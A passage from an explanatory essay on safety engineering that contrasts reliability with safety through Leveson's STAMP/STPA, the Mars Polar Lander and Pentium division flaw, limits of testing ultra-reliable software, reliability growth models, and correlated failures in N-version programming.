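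One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the flow of water when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. As programmed, it sounded the alarm and left the water flowing slowly. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

If the oil really was low, that could be called a component failure, but a better gearbox would have prevented the accident only on that occasion. Any other alarm at the same moment would have frozen the controls in the same dangerous position. Leveson points out that if the engineers had foreseen this sequence, they would have made the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve, rather than try to calculate the sequence's probability. That change would have removed the hazard without making any part more reliable.

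### If the specification included safety

A natural objection is that these systems simply had bad specifications. If the reactor's specification had included "never release the contents", the release would have counted as a failure, and a reliable reactor would also have been safe.

The objection is partly right, because high reliability is sufficient for safety when the specification includes both the system's goals and every constraint needed for safety. A system can meet such a specification only by meeting all the safety constraints, so one that is 99.9 per cent reliable will violate a safety constraint at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

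A reliability figure does not measure safety, because it combines failures that interrupt service with failures that cause harm. For example, a cautious chemical plant might shut down whenever a reading is doubtful. In a given year it has a 10 per cent chance of interrupting production and a 0.1 per cent chance of releasing gas. A second plant keeps running when a reading is doubtful, so it has only a 2 per cent chance of an interruption but a 1 per cent chance of a release. If the two events never happen in the same year, the cautious plant is 89.9 per cent reliable and the second is 97 per cent reliable, even though the second is ten times as likely to release gas.

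*Engineering a Safer World* therefore separates a system's mission, such as producing chemicals, from the constraints on how it may pursue that mission, such as not poisoning the neighbours. Calculating reliability against the constraints alone would make it coincide with safety, but only by defining reliability as safety.

In practice, nobody has the complete specification. Engineers measure reliability against the requirements they have written, so a missing requirement does not lower the measured reliability. The lander's software passed its tests for this reason. JPL concluded that a unit test would have caught the problem if the specification had required protection from the false signals. Constraints can also contradict each other. An automated train's doors must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. Even with both rules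 written down, the train is not safe until someone decides when each applies.

### Do software accidents come from requirements?

Leveson, who has read hundreds of accident reports over some 40 years, maintains that virtually all accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements. She says she has never seen an accident in which programmers had correct, complete and safe requirements but implemented them wrongly. If she is right, testing a program against its requirements, or even proving mathematically that it meets them, would have prevented almost none of these accidents.

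A claim about hundreds of unnamed reports is difficult to check, but Leveson's study of five spacecraft losses provides a small sample of named cases. Ariane 5 and the Mars Polar Lander fit the claim well. The 1998 loss of contact with SOHO, a solar observatory, fits only partly, because it involved errors in changing the ground software as well as mistakes in operating the spacecraft.

Some software failures come from mistakes in carrying out a requirement rather than from a bad requirement. The Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere in 1999 because navigators received thruster data in the wrong units. Young told Congress in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* that the contractor supplied the data in English units "rather than the specified metric units". The requirement was correct, but the software did not follow it. In the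 same year, an engineer entered a wrong constant into the software of a Titan rocket, which left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit. The Patriot's inconsistent time conversion also looks more like a programming mistake than a bad requirement.

Leveson could reply that better requirements for checking units and constants would have caught these errors. That may be true, but some required check could have caught any mistake, so this reply would make her claim true by definition rather than a finding about accidents.

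Leveson's larger collection of reports is not a random sample of accidents, and she has not published a list that others could classify. She complains that several investigations blamed the software without looking closely at how its developers made the error, which makes it hard to tell a bad requirement from a bad implementation.

Testing also affects which errors remain to cause accidents. It compares programs with their requirements, so it removes many implementation errors before a system enters service but leaves most flawed requirements in place. Even if programmers made both kinds of mistake equally often, most accident reports would involve flawed requirements. This would be a sign that testing works on the errors it can detect, and engineers who tested less would probably see more accidents from implementation errors. The weaker claim by Dulac and colleagues, that *most* software-related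 accidents come from errors in requirements, is easier to defend and is enough for Leveson's argument against relying on reliability.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is a model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Her book, as quoted in the blog post *System safety* (2018), reformulates safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". Designers first decide which constraints the system's behaviour must satisfy, such as keeping aircraft apart, and then design controls to enforce them. An accident means that the controls were inadequate, which can happen with or without a broken part.

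The basic unit of the model is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues commands that affect a process and receives feedback about its state. The controller uses this feedback to form a process model, which is its information about the state of the process, and uses the model to choose the next command. Thomas takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician Ross Ashby: a controller needs a suitable goal, the ability to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and an adequate model of it.

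The lander's computer could affect the engines, and its goal was reasonable. But it could not tell a jolt from a landing using a single sensor signal. Its process model placed the lander on the surface when it was still 40 metres up, and under that model, cutting off the engines was the right command.

### The steps of STPA

Analysts can look for such problems before an accident using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on STAMP. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes its four steps, which are easier to follow with the lander as an example.

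Analysts first define the system's boundary, the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to those losses. For the lander, the loss is the destruction of the spacecraft, and one hazard is that its engines are off while it is too high to survive the fall. The choice of losses determines how broad the analysis is. A chemical reactor exercise in Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists economic loss alongside deaths from toxic exposure, so being unable to produce the chemical is also a hazard. An analysis this broad includes much of what a reliability engineer would worry about.

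The second step is to draw the control structure. The flight computer commands the engines and receives feedback from the radar and the leg sensors.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The results for the command to cut off the lander's engines are as follows.

| How a command can be unsafe | Engine cut-off on the lander |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when safety requires it | The engines keep firing after touchdown and the lander tips over |
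| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The engines stop in the air and the lander falls |
| The controller gives it too early or too late | The engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown and the lander may tip over |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | Does not apply to a single command, but would apply to the braking thrust |

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. Thomas traces the command to cut off the engines in mid-flight back to a process model that showed the lander on the ground, then to a touchdown signal received in the air, and then to the vibration of the unfolding legs. None of these causes depends on a broken part, and each suggests a new requirement. The software could ignore the sensors until the legs have settled, for example, or clear any stored touchdown signal at 40 metres.

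The right scenario is easy to find in hindsight. In 1997, analysts would have had to think of the unfolding legs, and they could have done so only if someone who knew about the false signals had taken part. Practitioners find building scenarios difficult. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly because beginners get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

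The lander's systems engineers had already written a requirement that would have prevented the cut-off, so a better analysis of the spacecraft might only have produced the same requirement again. The programmers did not receive that requirement in full, and, according to JPL, test results about the false signals may not have reached the systems and software engineers in time. STAMP can also describe communication problems like these, because its control structures include organisations. In this case, the systems engineers controlled the design, with requirements as their commands and test results as their feedback. An analysis of the project's own control structure might have found the weakness in communication, although the managers would have needed a reason to commission one.

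### How STPA compares with older methods

Older methods focus on failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work back to combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson criticises the investigators of the lander's loss for recommending both, because the lander's flaw was in its design.

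A fault tree did, however, uncover another design flaw in the same lander. The software was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if no commands arrived for a set time. But it first waited for a command to arrive after landing, so it would never switch if the main receiver broke during the descent. Reviews and tests had missed this, and JPL found it only after the loss, when a fault tree led engineers to examine the code. Fault trees can therefore expose design flaws that matter when a part breaks, but they are much less likely to reveal one like the engine cut-off, in which nothing breaks.

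Accident statistics do not yet show how much the newer approach adds. Leveson (2026) writes in *Safety-III* that aviation in particular has used an approach based on systems theory to reduce accident rates significantly. In her 2003 white paper, she instead described commercial aviation as relying on component reliability targets, redundancy and fly-fix-fly. Both approaches may have helped, but a falling accident rate does not show how much each contributed.

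### Can design alone make a system safe?

Leveson sees an accident as evidence that the design did not control some hazard. Researchers in resilience engineering, a school associated with the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, doubt that any design can control every hazard. They argue that designs are always incomplete and that operators keep a system safe by adapting their work to situations the designers did not foresee. Most of these adaptations go unnoticed because they succeed, and investigators tend to see only the few that contribute to an accident.

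*Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of an American Airlines DC-10 whose cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, disabling the control cables that ran through it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had worried about this failure and taught himself to steer using only the engines, and he landed the aircraft safely.

Later events support Leveson. McCormick's skill saved one flight but did not protect the rest of the fleet. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. The door failed again in a later accident near Paris, which Leveson's white paper mentions.

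Leveson thinks that depending on such skill is dangerous and that designers who do so have not finished their work. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) also objects to Hollnagel's account of conventional safety engineering, which she says bears "very little or no resemblance" to actual practice. Much of the disagreement is about how well designers can predict what the parts of a system will do together. The lander case gives some support to both sides. Its engineers knew about the false signals and could have predicted the cut-off, but they did not, despite formal reviews and well-attended meetings. The lander also had no crew on board to adapt.

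The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect each other quickly, and that added safety devices can make matters worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept the danger but disagree that accidents are inevitable, because engineers can also remove hazards or simplify the system. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

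Designers can also leave room for human judgement without depending on it for everything. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing, because there is no time to ask a superior. Dulac and colleagues point out that the same sailor cannot order a landing to go ahead.

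## Whether design flaws can be given a probability and removed one at a time

Leveson objects to reliability figures and also to giving a design flaw any probability. She writes that an engineer who finds a design error should remove it rather than measure it "in order to convince someone that it will never cause an accident". She has also written that, for virtually every accident she has studied, the system's probabilistic risk assessment showed that the accident could not or would not happen. Most such assessments, she adds, include only random hardware failures and treat them as independent.

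This record is less damning than it sounds. Few regulators would let a company run a dangerous plant without a reassuring assessment, so plants that never have an accident have reassuring assessments too. And an assessment that leaves out design flaws will underestimate the risk whether or not those flaws can be given a probability.

### The mechanism and the process

IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argue that the word "systematic" has misled engineers here, although it correctly describes how a fault causes failures. If a program fails on a particular input, it will fail again whenever it gets that input with the same stored data and timing, until somebody removes the fault.

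Users of a program see what Littlewood and Strigini call the failure process, in which inputs arrive one after another and occasionally one triggers a fault. Nobody can predict when the next failure will come, because nobody knows exactly which inputs will arrive or which untried inputs would cause a failure. If engineers knew which inputs would cause a failure, they could fix the fault. Since they don't, Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers need probability for software as much as for hardware.

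Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the two sides are discussing different errors. Leveson's advice to remove an error rather than measure it applies to errors that engineers have found. Littlewood and Strigini are concerned with errors still hidden in a program when somebody has to decide whether to use it.

Leveson also complains that reliability is measured against a specification that may be dangerous, and this is harder to answer. Littlewood and Strigini would define a failure by its effect on the user, not by a departure from the written specification, so harm caused by following the specification would count as a failure. But testing can reveal such failures only if it reproduces the conditions that cause them. Engineers could have run the Mars Polar Lander's software through a million simulated landings and seen no failure if the simulator had left out the jolt of the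 unfolding legs.

### The operational profile

How often a fault causes a failure depends on how people use the program. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call the list of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies its operational profile. In other words, it is the probability distribution of the inputs that the program meets in use. If Q(x) is the probability of input x, and F is the set of inputs on which the program fails, then the probability of failure on the next input is

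p = the sum of Q(x) over every x in F.

The design determines F, and the environment determines Q. For the reactor program that stalls on negative numbers, F contains every list of readings that includes a negative number. At a plant whose sensors never return a negative number, p is zero. If a badly calibrated sensor at another plant dips below zero in one scan out of 500, p is 1 in 500 there, although the code is identical.

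To estimate p, testers therefore have to draw test inputs from Q. Musa and Ackerman tell testers to choose cases in proportion to their frequency in the profile, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue until the data support the target failure rate with the required confidence. This is often difficult. For example, Littlewood and Strigini point out that new office software tends to change the way its users work, so the profile shifts after the test. Littlewood (2000) writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers cannot use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

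### One flaw in every Pentium

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a design flaw that caused some calculations to fail. How often it did so depended heavily on the mix of inputs the processor received. The Pentium is hardware, but the flaw was in its design, and every early copy had it.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the Pentium chip under a microscope and traced the flaw to a 2,048-cell table used for division. The chip works out a quotient one digit at a time. At each step, it uses the first few binary digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far to look up a digit between −2 and 2. The digit only has to be roughly right, because a negative digit at the next step can correct one that was too large. Intel's engineers put one boundary of the table in the wrong place, so 16 cells that should have contained 2 contained 0. Eleven of those cells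 have no effect, but if a division reaches one of the other five, the digit is too far off for later steps to correct.

A division reaches one of those cells only after an unlikely series of digits, which happens for about 1 in 9 billion random pairs of numbers. Those pairs trigger the flaw every time. Gwennap (1994), in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, gives a test that anyone could type into a spreadsheet. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835, but a flawed Pentium gives 4,195,579.

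After a mathematics professor made the problem public in late 1994, Intel and IBM each estimated how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer. The IBM Research memo (1994) gives both sets of assumptions.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

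IBM's arithmetic is right, since 100 million divided by 4.2 million is about 24. Intel's assumptions give 9 million days, or about 25,000 years rather than 27,000, but this hardly matters when the two companies' estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000.

Intel arrived at its figure of 1 in 9 billion by assuming that users divide random strings of binary digits. IBM objected that they divide the results of ordinary sums. A computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so when it subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 it gets a number slightly below 3. Numbers just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 are the dangerous divisors. IBM ran simulations with amounts in dollars and cents and settled on a rough figure of 1 dangerous divisor in 1,000. It estimated that 1 in 100,000 numerators would then trigger the error, which gives 1 in 100 million overall.

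This accounts for a factor of 90. The rest of the gap comes from the number of divisions, where IBM's estimate is weak. IBM assumed that a user recalculates spreadsheets for 15 minutes a day at nearly 5,000 divisions a second. Gwennap replies that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, because only a few numbers change at a time. A division that came out right the first time will come out right on every repetition, so 4.2 million divisions present far fewer than 4.2 million separate chances of an error. This reply works only because the mechanism is deterministic, whereas a worn part might well fail on the second attempt.

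Other users got errors at very different rates. Gwennap estimated that someone who only used a word processor would never encounter the flaw, an engineer whose simulations performed 100 million divisions a day would get a wrong result about every three months, and a mathematician performing 9 billion a day would get one daily. According to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* (1994), the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt calculated that between 1 in 40 billion and 1 in a few thousand divisions would fail, depending on the application.

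Both companies had a stake in the estimate, since Intel wanted to avoid replacing millions of chips and IBM made a competing processor. For spreadsheet users, Intel's estimate was probably closer. Gwennap calls IBM's 1 in 100 million an extreme upper bound because it ignores how often people divide by whole numbers, which cannot trigger the flaw directly. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and notes that only the professor appears to have noticed the flaw in use. That is better evidence that the errors were harmless than that they were rare, because most affected only distant decimal places and the computer gave no warning.

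Both sides of the argument about probability can cite this case. Intel had found the flaw in its own tests months earlier and corrected the design for future chips. It then used its estimate to persuade owners of flawed chips that they did not need a replacement, the kind of use Leveson objects to. The estimate was an average and did not hold for the mathematician, who had an error a day. In December 1994 Intel gave in and offered every owner a new chip, at a cost of $475 million.

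But people could compare the flaw with physical breakdowns only by giving it a failure rate. Gwennap reports that a Pentium would break physically about once in 200 years, so the design flaw added very little to a typical spreadsheet user's risk of a failure.

### How much testing would a flight computer need?

A failure probability can exist even if no one can measure it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long measurement would take. They agree that a program is either correct or incorrect, but add that it receives a random series of inputs from its environment, so its errors also appear at random.

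Suppose the program fails with the same probability p on every input, independently of what happened before. It handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If it receives K inputs an hour for t hours, then n = Kt, and the probability of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

When p is very small, this is almost exactly 1 − exp(−Kpt), the formula for hardware with a constant failure rate λ equal to Kp. Even a program that never changes can therefore produce the same pattern of failures as a population of electronic parts midway through their service life.

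The assumption of independence is a simplification, because an aircraft's speed and height hardly change in a tenth of a second. If one set of readings triggers a fault, the next set probably will too. Butler and Finelli also point out that if p varied during a flight, engineers would need even more testing, because they would have to estimate p separately for each stage.

The main example is a flight control program whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be at most 1 in 10⁹. The program receives 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 per flight, so p, the probability of failure per input, can be at most 10⁻⁹ / 360,000, or about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years.

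Testing several copies at once shortens the wait. Identical copies are useful here because each can be tested on different inputs, even though they make poor backups for each other. With ten copies, which Butler and Finelli consider about as many as anyone could afford, the expected time to the first failure is still about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. A single failure would also give only a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

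Engineers can also use tests without failures to estimate an upper limit on a program's probability of failure. If the true probability of failure per demand were 1 in 1,000, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999^n, which drops to 1 per cent at about 4,600. So 4,600 representative demands without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 10,000, Littlewood and Strigini give 46,000 demands. That is feasible, and engineers ran such a test on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

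Littlewood cites the result that a continuously running program that has gone t₀ hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without one. This follows if every failure rate is assumed beforehand to be equally plausible. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. Claiming a 1 in 10⁹ chance of failure in the next 10 hours would therefore require about 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, the same impractical figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

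The difficulty comes from combining an extreme target with a high rate of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with the same target but only one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that many such systems exist, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input. A reactor's protection system does, however, benefit from being needed only rarely.

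Programs may still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a tentative estimate, based on US aviation records, that some avionics software fails at a rate of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. But analysts could make this estimate only after the aircraft had flown for a very long time, and a regulator has to decide whether to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers.

For the most demanding systems, the statisticians come close to Leveson's position. Littlewood and Strigini complain that some industries apply labels such as "10⁻⁹ probability of failure" without much thought about the evidence such labels would need. They think a well-founded claim of "better than 10⁻⁴" would be more useful. The experts who assessed Sizewell B before it opened likewise decided that their evidence supported 10⁻³ but not the required 10⁻⁴. A second look at the rest of the plant showed that 10⁻³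 was enough.

### Removing faults one at a time

Programmers usually correct the faults they find when testing a program, so its failure rate should fall. Engineers call this reliability growth. If they could extrapolate the trend, they could predict the reliability of the latest version without testing it from scratch.

Musa and Ackerman describe two models. In the basic model, all faults are equally likely to cause a failure, so every repair reduces the failure rate by the same amount. After m repairs the rate is λ₀(1 − m/N), where λ₀ is the initial rate and N is the total number of failures the program would ever produce. In the logarithmic model, some faults cause failures more often than others. Testers tend to find the more failure-prone faults first, so each repair reduces the rate by less than the one before. After m repairs the rate is λ₀ exp(−θm), where θ measures how quickly the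 reductions shrink.

Reliability growth models are useful for modest targets. In Musa and Ackerman's example, testers recorded 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, and the estimated failure rate fell from about 13 an hour to 0.85. Littlewood and Strigini call reliability growth modelling one of the most successful techniques available, and say that engineers can now usually tell whether its estimates are accurate.

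Butler and Finelli tried to extend such a trend to the reliability an aircraft needs. They used an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan had tested and repaired six programs. One program had the following probabilities of failure per input at successive stages of repair.

| Stage | Chance that an input fails | Fall since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | – |
| 2 | 10.7% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 98% |
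| 4 | 0.21% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 44% |
| 6 | 0.077% | 35% |

The program went from failing on almost every input to failing on fewer than one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability p, ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415m, where m is the stage. On this line, each repair removes about three quarters of the remaining failure probability. The line falls below the target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 bugs have been removed.

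But the programmers have to find each bug before they can remove it. By the same line, the 23rd bug would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because most of the improvement came in the first three stages. Between the third stage and the sixth, each repair removed only about a third of the remaining failure probability. At that rate the program would need about 65 further repairs rather than 17. Six data points are too few to establish either trend, let alone to extrapolate it across another eleven orders of magnitude.

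Littlewood has found diminishing returns from removing faults in every set of failure data his research centre has analysed. The faults that remain are harder to find, and removing one of them makes less difference. Testers ran one command and control system for 6,380 seconds before its mean time to failure reached 289 seconds, a ratio of 22 to 1. By the time the mean reached 1,054 seconds, they had run the system for 74,364 seconds, a ratio of 70 to 1.

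Data published in 1984 by Adams, a researcher at IBM, show that some faults cause problems far more often than others. Adams sorted the faults in nine large products by how often each would cause a problem. About a third were in the rarest class, where each fault would cause a problem only once in 5,000 years of use. At most about 1 per cent were in the most frequent class, where each would cause one roughly every 19 months.

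Multiplying the number of faults in each class by their frequency shows that, for the first product in Littlewood's table, the two classes whose faults caused failures most often contained 1.9 per cent of the faults and would have caused about two thirds of the failures. The class whose faults caused failures least often contained 34 per cent of the faults and would have caused less than 1 per cent of the failures. Fixing a few faults early therefore achieves most of what debugging can. Adams concluded that once a product had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical user would do better to install most fixes only after running into the problems they correct.

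Rare faults can matter when there are enough of them. A program with 1,000 faults from the rarest class would fail about once in five years. Each failure would reveal one fault, and removing it would reduce the failure rate by a thousandth. In an office program, the repair would hardly be worthwhile. If each failure could bring down an aircraft, repairing one fault at a time would never make the program acceptable.

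### When the repair is wrong

Most growth models assume that each repair succeeds, or smooth out the effect of the occasional one that doesn't. Littlewood regards this as the most serious objection to using them for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Suppose a fault causes a failure on one demand in a million. A programmer removes it but has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a new fault that causes a failure on one demand in 1,000. On average, the repair removes a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and adds one of 10⁻⁵, ten times as much.

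A program's earlier record gives little evidence of whether its latest repair introduced a new flaw. Britain's nuclear industry therefore treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability must be demonstrated from the beginning. Supporting a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand takes another 46,000 demands without a failure, even after a one-line correction. Updates can make a system less safe, as when an Airbus software update made the A320 more vulnerable to radiation. Repairs to trained models carry a similar risk.

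Engineers can sometimes remove a whole class of faults at once instead of repairing them one by one. Shirriff compared the old and new Pentium chips and found that Intel had corrected the division table by putting a 2 in every unused cell of the region with the missing entries. Newspapers had reported that Intel added just the five missing entries. With the whole region filled, no division could reach a wrongly empty cell, whether or not anyone had identified it. The new table was also simpler and used about a third less circuitry. This fix worked because Intel understood the cause of the flaw well enough to see which other cells it might affect.

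### Where learning from accidents works

Fly-fix-fly is reliability growth carried out in service, with accidents and near-accidents in place of failed tests. It has the same limits, but commercial aviation shows it can work very well under the right conditions.

Airlines accumulate far more operating experience than any test programme could. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs 15 million hours annually. A flaw that causes trouble once in 10 million hours would appear about every eight months, and correcting it would then protect every aircraft. A flaw that causes trouble once in a billion hours would take an average of 67 years to appear, possibly longer than the type stays in service. Fly-fix-fly can therefore reduce a fleet's failure rate to the lowest level detectable in its own flying hours, and not much lower.

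The experience also has to stay relevant. Aircraft designs change slowly enough for this, and Leveson says the same of nuclear plants. Regulators supervise both industries closely. In the chemical industry, fire, explosion and toxic release have remained the main hazards for many years, which has given engineers time to write what they learned into codes and standards.

Leveson reports that when aviation adopted new technology, such as computers that carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and screens that replace dials, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes. The lessons learned from older designs did not cover the new ones. Software makes this problem more likely because developers can change it quickly and often use it for tasks that no earlier system performed.

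Engineers who rely too heavily on past failures can underestimate other risks, as happened before the 1999 Titan launch that lost a Milstar satellite. In its risk analysis, the programme considered only problems that had occurred on previous launches, so it rated the preparation of software constants as low risk. A wrong constant caused the loss, which Leveson puts at $800 million for the satellite and $433 million for the launcher.

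Finally, people must be able to bear the accidents they learn from. The JetBlue flight in 2025 ended with 22 minor injuries and led to corrections on thousands of aircraft. Even after a fatal crash, the airline industry can investigate the cause and protect later passengers. The accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

Someone also has to act on what investigators find, or the same failure can happen again, as it did with the DC-10's cargo door.

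## Why redundant copies and independent versions fail together

Testing and repair leave some design flaws in place, so engineers have also tried to build systems that keep working when an input triggers one. An identical spare doesn't help if it receives the same input, as Ariane 5's twin computers did.

Identical copies can still help when their inputs or timing differ slightly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step. The pair survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many depended on the exact state of one machine. In a separate experiment, researchers slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail and ran it again. Depending on the fault, the program failed again 0 to 99 per cent of the time. Differences in timing or input therefore protect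 against only some flaws, and engineers rarely know beforehand which kind they have.

### N-version programming

A more ambitious remedy is N-version programming, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in the late 1970s. N teams each write the program from the same specification, without communicating. All N programs run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

In theory, voting among versions greatly improves reliability. If three versions each fail independently with probability p, at least two fail together with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 3 in a million when p is 1 in 1,000. Engineers can confirm a figure of 1 in 1,000 with a few thousand tests, so voting seemed to offer a way around the limits of testing. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions need not be very good. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of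 Independence in Multi-Version Programming* cites a suggestion that developers could buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Several industries adopted a more cautious form of the idea, in which the system goes to a safe state when two programs disagree, so it doesn't need a majority. The Airbus A310 has two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree, since the crew can land without it. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red.

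Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, and that communication is a defence against mistakes in the requirements. Voting among the versions' outputs is a poor defence against those mistakes, because every team follows the same specification. For example, three separately written programs for the Mars Polar Lander might well all have cut off the engines too early.

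### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately written versions of a program tend to fail together, even if nothing connects the programmers. This happens even though it seems reasonable to expect such programmers to make unrelated mistakes.

Imagine everyone who might be asked to write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose version would fail on input x. In effect, θ(x) measures how difficult x is. Now choose two of these programmers at random. On one particular input their failures are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². But the system receives many different inputs, drawn from its operational profile. Averaged over that profile, a single version fails with probability E[θ], and both versions fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance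 of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

An engineer who assumed independence would get (E[θ])². Var(θ) is the resulting error, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that a version fails on a hard input with probability θ = 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate of 1 in a million that would hold if their failures were independent. The rate is higher because the first version fails only on hard inputs, where the second version's chance of failing is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

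A vote among three such versions fails on 2.8 per cent of the hard inputs, or 0.028 per cent of all inputs. That is between three and four times better than a single version, but if the versions failed independently, the improvement would be more than 300 times. If most programmers would get an input wrong, voting makes failure on that input more likely. With θ = 0.6, a three-way vote fails on 65 per cent of the hard inputs, and adding more versions pushes the figure towards 100 per cent.

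Eckhardt and Lee also considered a distribution of difficulty they thought realistic, in which a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to reduce the probability of failure below 10⁻⁹, but under their model 17 are needed.

The result is an average over all the pairs that programmers might have written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Engineers also can't use it to calculate the reliability of a real system, because estimating θ(x) would require many independently written versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for a system just because it contains two versions with 10⁻³ each. Engineers have to measure the pair itself, which requires the enormous tests that the second version was supposed to avoid.

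### Deliberately different methods

One way out is to make the teams work differently, so that they find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each development method its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, they fail together with probability

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

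Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the 1 per cent of inputs that are hard for method A are all easy for method B, and vice versa, the two versions never fail together. In principle, therefore, two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes real pairs of faults in two reactor protection programs where one fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a 1 into a 0, so at least one program was always right. Nobody had planned this. To arrange it on purpose, a manager would have to know which inputs each method makes hard. The most obvious choice, a different programming language for each team, does not seem to be enough, because Bishop found little relationship between the language and the number of shared faults.

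### The launch interceptor experiment

Until the mid-1980s nobody had run a proper test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran one with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and used the combined results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other.

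A program entered the experiment only if it passed 200 randomly generated test cases. Each program got a different set, because a shared set could have filtered out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 true-or-false outputs differed from the reference program's.

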